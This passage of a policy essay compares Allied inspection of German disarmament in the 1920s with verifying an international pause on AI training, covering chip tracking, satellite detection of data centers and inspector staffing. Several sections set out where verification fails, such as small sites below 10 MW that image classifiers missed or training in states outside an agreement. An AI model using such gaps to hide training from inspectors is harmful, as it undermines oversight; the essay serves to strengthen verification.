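Until 1922 the Allies complained mainly about missed deadlines. By August 1921 their military advisers reported that the German army was down to 100,000 men and that the listed weapons had been destroyed. Germany still had paramilitary groups, an oversized police force and arms factories that had not been converted to civilian use.

Inspection almost ceased for nearly two years after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923. Germany refused to cooperate with inspectors from those two countries. The commissions made only three visits that year, and the British then declined to continue without their French and Belgian colleagues. Germany accepted a general inspection only after an Allied ultimatum in May 1924.

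This round of Allied inspections began on 8 September 1924. Burns and Urquidi count almost 800 visits in six weeks, and another count is slightly above 800, or about 19 a day in either case. The inspectors found that Germany had revived the banned General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had still not converted many factories. A fuller Allied report in June 1925 listed thirteen kinds of violation.

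The number of visits was high even by modern standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University analysis (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). That is about 58 a week, while the Control Commission made more than 130 visits a week at its busiest. The two may not involve the same amount of work, but inactivity clearly does not explain why the Control Commission missed Lipetsk.

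Germany also gave up an enormous amount of equipment. The US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* lists about 60,000 gun barrels, 130,000 machine guns, 6 million rifles and carbines, and more than 15,000 fighters and bombers. The figures come from a speech Hitler made on 16 March 1935, when he brought back conscription and had good reason to exaggerate Germany's disarmament. Even if Germany had given up far less, its army would have lacked the weapons for a major war.

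Hale writes that the Control Commission also made it difficult to evade the treaty inside Germany, which was one reason the Reichswehr looked to the Soviet Union. There it had to bring in most of its equipment and could train only a few pilots a year. The army's willingness to accept these difficulties suggests that the inspections were at least partly effective.

Burns and Urquidi conclude that no important evasion escaped the inspectors. They base this on captured German documents but acknowledge that people who break treaties may not leave written records for historians to find. They also say that the Allies did not know about the early work in the Soviet Union, which became public only in 1926. Their conclusion is therefore plausible for violations inside Germany, but not for the program as a whole.

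### What the treaty banned outside Germany

Some of the work in the Soviet Union was possible because no rule clearly forbade it. Much of the rest was forbidden, but no inspector had the right or the means to check. Better drafting can close gaps in the law, but closing gaps in inspection requires access.

Article 171 banned making poison gas and tanks in Germany or importing them. It did not mention plants abroad, such as the gas plant near Samara. Burns and Urquidi think that a private German firm could probably make forbidden weapons abroad without breaking the treaty, even if the army paid for them. Their reading is reasonable for the factories, but it does not cover the schools.

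In Article 179, which appears in the US State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, Germany promised not to send any military, naval or air mission to a foreign country. It also promised to take measures to stop its nationals from leaving to give military instruction abroad. Seeckt's team of air advisers in 1924 and the instructors at Lipetsk and Kama seem to be clear breaches. The army discharged its officers before they left, which made them harder to trace but made no legal difference, because the article covered all German nationals.

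Article 170 banned importing arms into Germany and making them there for other countries. It therefore covered any Soviet-made shells that GEFU brought home and any tank that a German firm built for the school at Kama.

Article 203 gave the commissions authority only over clauses with a time limit, and none of these three articles had one. Burns and Urquidi report 23 time limits, covering about half of the treaty's military terms. Supervision of the permanent bans presumably fell to the Allied ambassadors and later to the League of Nations, but the treaty did not make this clear. The division was less strict in practice, since the Allies kept pressing Germany for laws against arms exports.

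An early dispute shows how much could depend on which article the inspectors cited. The naval inspectors found a German firm making conning towers for submarines, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The Germans refused to show them the drawings or stop the work. The inspectors called this a breach of the ban on building submarines, a charge that Burns and Urquidi consider tenuous. Article 170 seems to fit better, since it banned making war material for other countries, but it was one of the articles without a deadline.

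| Activity | Did the treaty forbid it? | Could the Control Commission check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tank in Germany for Kama | Yes, Articles 170 and 171 | In the German factory, but not at Kama |
| Teaching at Lipetsk or Kama | Yes, Article 179 | No |
| Advising Soviet flying schools | Yes, Article 179 | No |
| Making gas near Samara through a private firm | Probably not | No |
| Bringing Soviet-made shells to Germany | Yes, Article 170 | On arrival, though its authority was unclear |

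### Territory: sites in a state outside the agreement

Lipetsk is the simplest example of an inspection gap, because it lay on Soviet soil, where Allied officers had no right to go. Sending more inspectors to Berlin would not have given the Allies access to it.

But the work at Lipetsk also left traces in Germany, where the inspectors had rights. Crates passed through Stettin, officers disappeared from the army list, and the defense ministry paid the bills. A commission with clear authority over Article 179 could have asked where the missing officers had gone. The army might have lied, but it would have had to invent an answer for every man and keep the answers consistent.

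Like the Allied inspectors, inspectors of an AI pause would be unable to inspect work done in a state outside the agreement, so a developer could train a model there. They could still examine companies and people in member states. If the agreement banned members' companies from helping with forbidden training abroad, inspectors could ask for records of payments, chip exports and contracts with foreign data centers. Their mandate would have to include this power explicitly, because a ban on conduct abroad is of little use if they can inspect only domestic data centers.

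A state that joins an agreement can accept far more intrusive inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Allies never offered Germany equal access in return for inspection.

States have also promised each other not to block surveillance from outside. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar national monitoring systems, and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties. An AI agreement among many states would therefore need new provisions to get the same protection, and these would not bind states that stayed outside the agreement.

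### Time: obligations that outlast the inspectors

Allied inspectors could not start work until the treaty took effect in January 1920, nearly seven months after Germany signed it. Nobody could check what was happening in the meantime, and hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. Germany also said it had already destroyed large quantities of equipment. The Allies could neither confirm nor disprove this, and the figures were still in dispute years later.

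Air inspection weakened before the other Allied inspections. The small committee that replaced the air commission in 1922 needed German permission for most of its visits, so when the first Fokkers reached Lipetsk in 1925, it could hardly make a surprise inspection even at an airfield in Germany. The committee closed in August 1926.

The Control Commission left on 31 January 1927, although it concluded in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm. The bans on tanks, gas and military aircraft remained in force. One dispute, over fortifications on the eastern border, was still open. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of them, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. Germany refused to admit a new inspection team but accepted visits from individual technical experts, who confirmed the demolitions by mid-1927. The visits worked because both sides had agreed on a short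 list of structures that could not be moved.

For everything else, the Allies had only a right of investigation through the League of Nations. A semi-official German statement, reported in the New Zealand Herald's *League Council to Meet* (1926), acknowledged that Germany was bound to submit to League investigations but said it would firmly resist "any perpetuation of the existing form of control". The League of Nations' *Rules adopted by the Council for the exercise of the right of investigation* (1926) set out the procedure, but no government ever asked for an inspection and the League never carried one out. During those years, Kama opened, Tomka began its trials and Lipetsk reached its full size.

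A training pause could leave similar gaps in inspection, both at the start and later on. If the limit took effect before inspectors had counted the chips, they would have no reliable starting figure to check later declarations against. The MIRI draft would shorten this first gap by requiring large groups of chips to be declared within 120 days, though the declarations would still need checking. Later, governments might fund an inspectorate for a few years and then let its mandate lapse while the limit on training stayed in force.

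An AI inspectorate could also become ineffective while still operating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods continually. If each revision required every member's consent, the mandate could be out of date long before it expired.

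The League's unused right shows the weakness of a system that waits for a government to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that governments have historically not demanded special inspections of suspected states backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would spare governments the political damage of accusing a partner, but states would first have to agree on what counts as unusual, and they could dispute the definition again whenever a trigger embarrassed one of them.

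The Ruhr crisis supports another of their proposals, a permanent international inspectorate. In their data, treaties between two parties used the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent. The Control Commission's officers came from the victors' armies, so when two of those armies marched into the Ruhr, Germany had a ready reason to shut the officers out. Inspectors employed by a neutral body might have kept working, although a government that wanted them gone could have found another excuse.

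### Permitted use: lawful work on the same equipment

Inspectors could see German civil aviation, but its military value was hard to prove. The Allies at first restricted the performance of German civil aircraft. Germany argued that it should not lose the benefits of airmail, advertising and sport flying, and the Allies gradually gave way. The Paris Air Agreement of 1926 then let German firms build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, so an inspector could have examined one in its German factory and found nothing illegal. Those designs became a basis for aircraft that the army later tested at Lipetsk.

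In 1920, the weapons inspectors had trouble telling military goods from civilian ones. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertilizer or gunpowder. Bingham complained that factories used practically the same machines to make sporting rifles and military ones. General Morgan asked whether a field kitchen was war material and found no answer in the treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect dual use, where the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes, to be harder to handle in AI than in earlier arms control. They write that the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. The contrast with sarin is fair, but AI differs much less from what inspectors faced under Versailles, since rifle machinery and fertilizer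 plants raised the same problem.

The difficulty of inspection also depends on the rule. To enforce a limit on training compute, an inspector has to establish whether a job was training and how many operations it used, but does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. A data center may lawfully spend most of its time answering customers' questions or running small experiments. An inspector walking between the racks could not tell this work from a forbidden training run, because both use the same chips. The records of each job would show the difference if they were complete and genuine.

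An AI inspector with good records would have an advantage over a visitor to a German flying school, who could only guess what the army planned for the students, because a forbidden training run happens on the chips themselves.

Occasional visits would not be enough, though. Even 760 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in under six weeks, so an inspector who came every three months could find lawful work on every visit and miss an entire run between them. Continuous records would therefore matter more than the number of inspections, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the same priority.

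Some lawful work would still help a developer prepare for the end of a pause. Under the MIRI draft, a company could run experiments below 10^22 FLOP without approval, unless the draft's separate limits on research forbade them. The results might improve a much larger run later, just as a record-breaking aircraft helped German designers prepare a fighter. Companies would also have good commercial reasons to ask for wider exemptions, as German aviation firms did before 1926, and each exemption would add to the lawful work that inspectors had to distinguish from forbidden training.

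### Who would do the inspecting

The Allies could staff the Control Commission with army officers who already knew the weapons they were looking for. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand large training runs, and most of them work for the companies it would inspect.

AI companies pay far more than international organizations do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban also limits its staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. The researchers advise an AI inspectorate to learn from this.

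Money could solve part of the problem. The Control Commission had 337 officers, and paying that many specialists $1 million each would cost $337 million a year, which a group of large states could afford. Conflicts of interest would be harder to remove, because an inspector who expected to return to the industry might hesitate to offend a future employer. Banning inspectors from industry jobs for some years after they leave would reduce the risk but make recruitment even harder.

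Company pauses have nothing like this yet. METR and Redwood Research looked for vulnerabilities in the pilot review at OpenAI that Reuters reported in 2026, but such a review does not establish whether a training run has stopped. To confirm the September pause, an outsider would have needed the job records for all the chips OpenAI was using at the time, including any it rented.

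## What the Allies learned, and why they did not act

The Allies could not send inspectors to the Soviet Union, but from December 1926 anyone who read the newspapers could learn that the Reichswehr had been working there. No Allied government tried to stop the work.

Learning about a breach and ending it are separate steps. A hint, such as long crates on a quay at Stettin, is information that fits a breach but also has an innocent explanation. Detection means a government knows enough to act with confidence. Public proof is evidence that convinces people outside the government and that the accused cannot plausibly deny. Enforcement is what the other parties do to stop or punish the breach. The order can vary, since a newspaper may publish proof of a breach that no intelligence service has detected.

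| Date | What came out | Where it came from | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1920 | German help for the Red Army against Poland | Polish military mission | Hint |
| April and May 1922 | A supposed military annex to the Treaty of Rapallo | A Riga newspaper, then *The Times* | Hint, though the text was false |
| June 1925 | Thirteen kinds of violation inside Germany | The Allies and their Control Commission | Public proof, with some enforcement |
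| Early December 1926 | The Junkers company's work in the Soviet Union | A Junkers memorandum | Proof, for a few deputies |
| 3 December 1926 | Munitions shipped from Russia to Germany | *Manchester Guardian* | Public proof |
| 16 December 1926 | The army's Soviet dealings | Philipp Scheidemann, in the Reichstag | Public proof |
| August 1927 to early 1928 | Captain Lohmann's secret naval funds | A journalist, then a political scandal | Public proof |
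| May 1928 | A stock of poison gas in Hamburg | A fatal leak | Hint |
| March 1929 | Military aircraft, some of them kept abroad | *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly | Hint |
| January 1930 | Eight kinds of violation | The British General Staff | Detection, in an internal report |
| Early 1932 | Continuing German-Soviet military work | The British military attaché in Berlin | Detection, in an internal report |

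Only the findings of 1925 led to any enforcement, and they concerned violations inside Germany.

### Early warnings

Poland gave the first warning. Johnson's evidence that the Reichswehr helped the Red Army in 1920 includes a report that the Polish military mission sent to the Allied high command on 7 July. Poland was at war with Soviet Russia and had reason to make Germany look bad, so the Allies could easily discount the report.

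A false story that the Treaty of Rapallo had a secret annex of twelve articles reached *The Times* on 6 May 1922. Hale writes that people did not take it seriously at the time, and that the scandal of December 1926 revived the suspicion. The story may even have protected the real partnership, because both governments could truthfully deny the annex while keeping quiet about the contract that the German army had signed with Junkers in March 1922.

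By 1925 the Allies had much better evidence from inside Germany. Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), a Reuters dispatch from London, describes a published report in which the Control Commission accused the Germans of concealing weapons and the military training of young people. General Morgan had already publicly given his own account, and Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925) used it to remind readers in a small New Zealand town that the disarmament work, meant to take six months, was unfinished after five years.

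The Allies could also put pressure on Germany. Their troops were due to leave the northern zone of the Rhineland, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925, but the Allies kept them there and told Germany that they would go once it had dealt with the violations. Burns and Urquidi think the Germans had a fair complaint at first, because the Allies did not list the violations in detail until June. In October the arms maker Krupp at last began to demolish its large gunmaking plants. The troops had left by the end of January 1926, although the two sides had not settled their disputes over the General Staff, the strength of the police and the secret military associations.

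Routledge's summary of Richard Shuster's history *German Disarmament After World War I* lists the effectiveness of united Allied policies backed by sanctions among the book's main themes. The Cologne episode fits that theme well, but pressure was not the only cause. The Locarno treaties of October 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, had also made both sides more willing to compromise.

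### Three weeks in December 1926

In early December 1926 Junkers, which had lost a lot of money at Fili, gave leading members of the Reichstag copies of a memorandum about its work in the Soviet Union. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* reported that German-funded plants in Russia had been sending weapons to the German army, under a headline that began "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany!" On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, the Social Democrat who had proclaimed the republic in 1918, presented the information to the full Reichstag. The next day the government of Chancellor Wilhelm Marx lost a vote of no confidence.

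During those weeks the Allies were settling the terms on which their inspectors would leave. On 11 December, eight days after the newspaper report and five days before Scheidemann's speech, they announced at Geneva that the Control Commission would leave on 31 January 1927. In the same week the Nobel Committee honored the foreign ministers who had negotiated at Locarno: Gustav Stresemann of Germany, Aristide Briand of France and Austen Chamberlain of Britain.

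Johnson describes the withdrawal as happening just as the first revelations were becoming public. But the Allies had eight weeks after the *Guardian* report, and more than six after Scheidemann's speech, to postpone it.

The public proof covered munitions and factories, but apparently not the flying school at Lipetsk, which had just finished its second season. The tank school at Kama had not yet opened. Even so, importing Soviet-made shells broke Article 170 of the treaty, so the Allies had a clear violation to raise with Berlin.

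The fall of the government did not stop rearmament. The German Nationalists, who had no objection to it, also voted against Marx, and at the end of January they joined his next cabinet. Stresemann stayed on as foreign minister, and the work in the Soviet Union kept growing. According to Johnson, at the peak in 1931 the three bases held hundreds of people, and thousands of German engineers and scientists worked elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

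Burns and Urquidi conclude from German documents that the Germans did not step up their illegal work after the inspectors left. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the navy's hidden spending, which roughly tripled between 1928 and 1933, and it is wrong about the work in the Soviet Union. They wrote in 1968, long before historians could use the Russian archives. But the German and Soviet armies had agreed on the tank school in 1926, so some of the growth was planned before the inspectors left, and exposure did not prevent it.

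### The final report and a doubtful quotation

One explanation for the Allies' silence is that the Control Commission's final report contained no "smoking gun", so London and Paris could ignore it. The *Guardian* headline seems to contradict this, but the newspaper was reporting on shipments from the Soviet Union, where the commission had no access. The commission's officers reported on Germany, where several of the remaining disputes were about organization, such as the disguised General Staff, and the Germans could argue about these indefinitely.

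By January 1927 ministers in London and Paris had both sets of evidence. The commission may have lacked conclusive proof, but that does not explain why the governments did nothing.

The report's best-known line is that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". War on the Rocks quotes this as the commission's own wording but gives no source. Johnson's later paper paraphrases the same judgment and cites Barton Whaley's *Covert German Rearmament* instead of the report. Whaley's book is a study of deception published in 1984, more than half a century after the inspectors left.

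The quotation sounds more like General Morgan's public complaints than a document that officers of several governments had to agree on, though it is only a guess that he wrote it. It is also harsher than other Allied assessments. In November 1925 the Allies' military committee at Versailles had credited the Germans with "genuine efforts" to disarm, and by then Germany had destroyed enormous quantities of weapons. The final report may have been just as harsh, but unless someone finds the sentence in the original report, it is safer to treat it as a later historian's account of what the commission thought.

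### More scandals, and a trial

The press exposed Captain Lohmann's film company in August 1927, and by early 1928 the affair had forced the defense minister, Otto Gessler, to resign. In a 2022 interview with the University of Notre Dame's Nanovic Institute for European Studies, Johnson said the scandal also showed that Germany was building submarines and aircraft. The Allies again did nothing. Johnson said he was most surprised in his research by how much people knew at the time and how little anyone did about it.

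In May 1928 phosgene escaped from a tank at Hugo Stoltzenberg's works in Hamburg and killed about ten people. Stoltzenberg had worked as a contractor on the gas plant near Samara. The leak hinted at chemical weapons work but did not prove it, because the chemical industry also uses phosgene to make dyes.

*Die Weltbühne*, edited by the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser in March 1929 about aviation spending in the German budget. Kreiser hinted that the army had military aircraft and that some of them were not always in Germany, but he did not say where they went. In November 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. The trial drew far more attention to the article than it had received in 1929, and foreign governments could infer from the verdict that Kreiser's hints were at least partly true.

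Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, noticed the same contradiction in another case that year. The German government insisted that the Stahlhelm, a large veterans' league, had no military significance, yet a German court imprisoned a Polish journalist for spying on one of the league's rallies.

### What Allied intelligence knew

After the inspectors left, the Allies depended on attachés, secret sources and published material. The staff of the committee at Versailles, chaired by Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, searched German newspapers and trade catalogues. They learned from a press article that seaplanes had taken part in naval maneuvers in September 1928. They also found a catalogue in which the aircraft maker Rohrbach openly advertised military planes, which it planned to build at its Copenhagen branch.

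In February 1929 the committee submitted a dossier on German officers abroad, whose service in foreign armies it considered a breach of Article 179. It had the names and ranks of dozens of men, all in South American armies. Article 179 also covered the instructors at Lipetsk and Kama, but none of the committee's complaints that Burns and Urquidi describe concerned the Soviet Union.

The British General Staff knew a great deal about violations inside Germany. In January 1930 its chief, General Milne, surveyed eight kinds. His staff had found a section called "Generalstab" in the defense ministry's telephone directory, though the official army list left it out. The attaché in Berlin estimated that in 1929 the German army had given about 7,000 men more training than the treaty allowed. British sources had also identified eight German plants making illegal weapons.

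Milne knew much less about German work abroad. He had information on arms manufacture in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland, and knew that a Swedish firm was building armored vehicles for the German army. He believed, correctly, that the Germans practiced armored warfare with dummies and tractors, but the first courses with real tanks had already taken place at Kama. Burns and Urquidi's summary of his report mentions neither Kama nor Lipetsk.

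In his report on 1931, Marshall-Cornwall noted that German-Soviet military collaboration was continuing, though he thought relations had become less cordial. The British army therefore knew about the partnership by early 1932 at the latest, and his wording suggests it had known earlier. The public could also read about it in Cecil Melville's *The Russian Face of Germany*, published in London in 1932, which Hale lists as the main popular account.

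It is still unclear when British intelligence first learned of Lipetsk or Kama by name. Only a few British staff reports from the period were open to researchers when Burns and Urquidi wrote. The evidence on French and Polish intelligence is thinner still, although Poland had the most to fear from the partnership. *Spying on the Reich*, a New York Journal of Books review of a book on espionage against Nazi Germany, describes British, French, Polish and Czech agencies as seeking precise information much more urgently after Hitler came to power in 1933, the year the bases closed.

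Burns and Urquidi judge that attachés and ordinary intelligence were as effective as the inspectors. Milne's survey supports this for violations inside Germany. But this does not show that either method worked in the Soviet Union, where neither the inspectors nor the attachés are known to have found a base while it was operating.

### Complaints that nobody had to answer

Foch's committee sent its complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that supervised the peace treaties. From 1928 the British representative refused to sign any protest to Germany. He argued that authority over German disarmament had passed from the conference to the League of Nations.

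No government asked the League to investigate, so even an accurate complaint could lead to no action. The committee's complaints dropped sharply in 1930. Burns and Urquidi found only one from that year, about the disposal of 1,600 police buildings. They attribute the drop more to the split in the conference, which closed in 1931, than to a lack of evidence.

An agreement on AI training could have the same fault if one body collected reports of violations and another had to decide how to respond. The members would need to agree in advance who must respond to a report, and by when.

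### Why the Allies did nothing

Britain and France had disagreed about enforcement from the start. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, argued for occupying the Ruhr if Germany did not comply. David Lloyd George, his British counterpart, thought this was the worst way to get the treaty carried out, and the Italian prime minister refused to join any threat to occupy more territory. In January 1921 the Allies could not agree to put such a threat in a note to Germany, so they decided to leak the threat to the press.

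France and Britain also meant different things by disarmament. French officials wanted "moral disarmament", which required evidence that Germany had lost the desire to use force as well as the means. The British mainly wanted the existing weapons dismantled quickly. *Disarming Germany* (Hauser, 2023) attributes part of this difference to France's fear of the German army and Britain's worries about sea power and new aircraft. If so, the secret flying school at Lipetsk should have troubled London more than a tank school. British silence about Lipetsk suggests that London either did not know about it or thought it too small to matter.

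France had already tried acting without Britain when it occupied the Ruhr, and had withdrawn its troops in the summer of 1925. After that, France was unlikely to send them back over a shipment of shells.

British leaders had come to see Germany as a potential partner. Locarno had guaranteed the border between France and Germany, and Germany had joined the League in September 1926. Publicly accusing Germany that December might have wrecked the settlement, weakened Stresemann at home, and pushed Germany closer to Moscow. Briand had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel. In the final negotiations, he gave up the French demand for permanent supervision of the Rhineland after the British and Germans objected.

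Friendship with Germany did not bring Britain and France closer together. *Austen Chamberlain and Britain's relationship with France, 1924-1929* argues that their relations grew tenser after Locarno because Chamberlain was losing faith in Briand. The British government also planned on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years.

The United States had rejected the treaty, and a War on the Rocks article describes American policymakers as indifferent. The article also says British and American companies were eager for business in Germany and the Soviet Union. Commercial interest probably made it easier for governments to stay silent, but the article gives no example of a company persuading a government to do so.

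The division between Britain and France probably mattered most, because the Allies could still put pressure on Germany. In 1927 their troops remained in the Rhineland outside the Cologne zone, which they had left only after making Germany act on its treaty violations. They could similarly have made an early withdrawal from the rest depend on Germany ending its military work in the Soviet Union, but both governments would have had to want this. The troops left in 1930, five years ahead of the treaty's schedule, while the schools at Lipetsk and Kama were still running.

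### The case for restraint

Many informed people at the time thought the violations did not justify a crisis. Milne wrote that the German army was "not a menace to the peace of Europe". He thought its leaders knew how weak it was and were preparing for a distant future.

Marshall-Cornwall thought it unfair to exaggerate the threat, because the Germans had modernized their equipment only slightly and could justify most of it as self-defense. He described an antitank gun that the army passed off as a wooden dummy. The barrel was wood, but the carriage, shield and sights were real, so soldiers could have fitted a steel barrel in a few hours. He took this as evidence that many of the treaty's restrictions were futile, and argued that keeping petty rules in force forever would only produce petty evasions.

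Burns and Urquidi cite figures from the historian F. L. Carsten that support the two officers' view of the immediate danger. In 1931 the German army had ten tanks in operation and 70 military aircraft. In March 1933 it had enough ammunition for fourteen days of fighting.

British politicians such as Austen Chamberlain also believed that a political settlement would do more for peace than enforcing every clause of the treaty. General Morgan disagreed and wanted strict enforcement. His policy would have required the Allies to keep using force, or credibly threatening it, for years after their voters had tired of the war.

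The argument for restraint was weaker when applied to the future. Milne warned that the Germans were laying the foundations for a large expansion "when the political situation may permit it". Early in 1932 Marshall-Cornwall wondered whether the growing violations would lead to the collapse of the whole treaty. He expected a more aggressive political movement in Germany within months.

Restraint was therefore a reasonable policy only if the Allies were ready to respond when German politics changed. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. France reduced its army by 10 percent that year and took no serious defense measures until 1936. In Britain, Neville Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, ordered cuts to an already low defense budget.

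## Detecting a hidden AI training run in another country

The German army signed its contract with Junkers in March 1922, and the press exposed the work in the Soviet Union in December 1926, almost five years later. Governments looking for a hidden AI training run would have better tools than the Allies had, including satellites, but much less time, because a large run can finish within a month.

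Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a training limit into three tasks: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the limit, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known sites. If every new chip did go to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

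### Size against time

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be a hundred times larger than the MIRI draft allows. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The site's 100,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), assuming 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers, network and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, use about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a site with current hardware would need less power for the same training run.

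With a tenth of the chips, the run takes ten times as long and draws a tenth of the power.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | 290 days |

The Germans used Lipetsk for about eight years, which is a hundred times as long as the 29-day run and ten times as long as the 290-day run. Only the site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and its owner would probably do better to wait for faster hardware. But the same site could reach the MIRI limit in a month. A low limit therefore makes the search much harder for inspectors, because even small sites could soon exceed it.

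Training runs also stop for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians have to be nearby to replace parts and reseat cables, so more people know that the site exists.

### Chip sales and other supplies

Sales records show how many chips a manufacturer has made and who first bought them, but not what the chips are doing and often not where they are. The countries that produce chips can collect these records without the host country's consent.

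Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could find owners for many of the chips that Epoch AI has not yet traced to companies, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is still ten times the number of chips in the 29-day example. Epoch's totals are also uncertain because it bases its sales figures on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Inspectors with a legal right to see manufacturers' order books should be able to produce more accurate totals.

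*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI study (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to find secret data centers. This is partly because few companies make the chips, and partly because several medium-sized sites may become able to train one model together, so that no single site has to be large. The study also describes chips that could prove their approximate location by how quickly they answer servers around the world. This would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip, and chips already in use would need an extra processor.

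Other suppliers can reveal a site before it opens. Epoch has learned about data centers from a construction contractor, a grid operator's announcements and the air quality permits that American sites need for their diesel generators. Marshal Foch's staff similarly found illegal military aircraft listed in a German manufacturer's catalogue. Foreign suppliers can provide this information even if the host country objects, but permits help only where the authorities publish them. Small sites leave fewer such traces because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

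### What satellite images show

Epoch recognizes an AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation outside the building. It then counts and measures the cooling fans to estimate the site's power, and uses that to estimate the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its chip estimates are less certain because it usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has bought.

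Epoch AI's survey of data centers covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, according to its *Methodology*. That was up from about 15 percent in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites. Those sites had the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, while chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of 15 million. By September 2026 the survey had grown to 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch has since reported on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

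The 46 percent figure is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch mostly chooses sites by size and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the missing 54 percent includes many data centers it has not tried to find. The sites it did find were mostly not secret, and Epoch usually starts from an announcement or a news story. For example, its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew.

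The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown sites. Analysts can also use images to check an owner's claims. In April 2025 the company building a data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure was complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

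Satellites don't require the host country's consent, so they are the obvious first method for checking a suspected country. Their main weakness is that they can miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that would look odd on a building of its size, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

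The 130 MW site in the worked example would therefore be easy to recognize, even though it is smaller than the average of about 200 MW across the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. The 13 MW site would be just above the range where the classifier failed. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government had hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

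Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a data center started operating. Unlike satellites, drones and aircraft need access to the host country's airspace. Neither thermal images nor ordinary photographs can show whether the chips are training a model.

### Data centers under water

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined the suggestion that a state might evade a treaty by putting a data center on the seabed, and found it possible but unlikely. Existing underwater data centers are tiny compared with the one in the 29-day example. Large training runs also need frequent repairs, which would be very difficult under water. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would have a reason to try.

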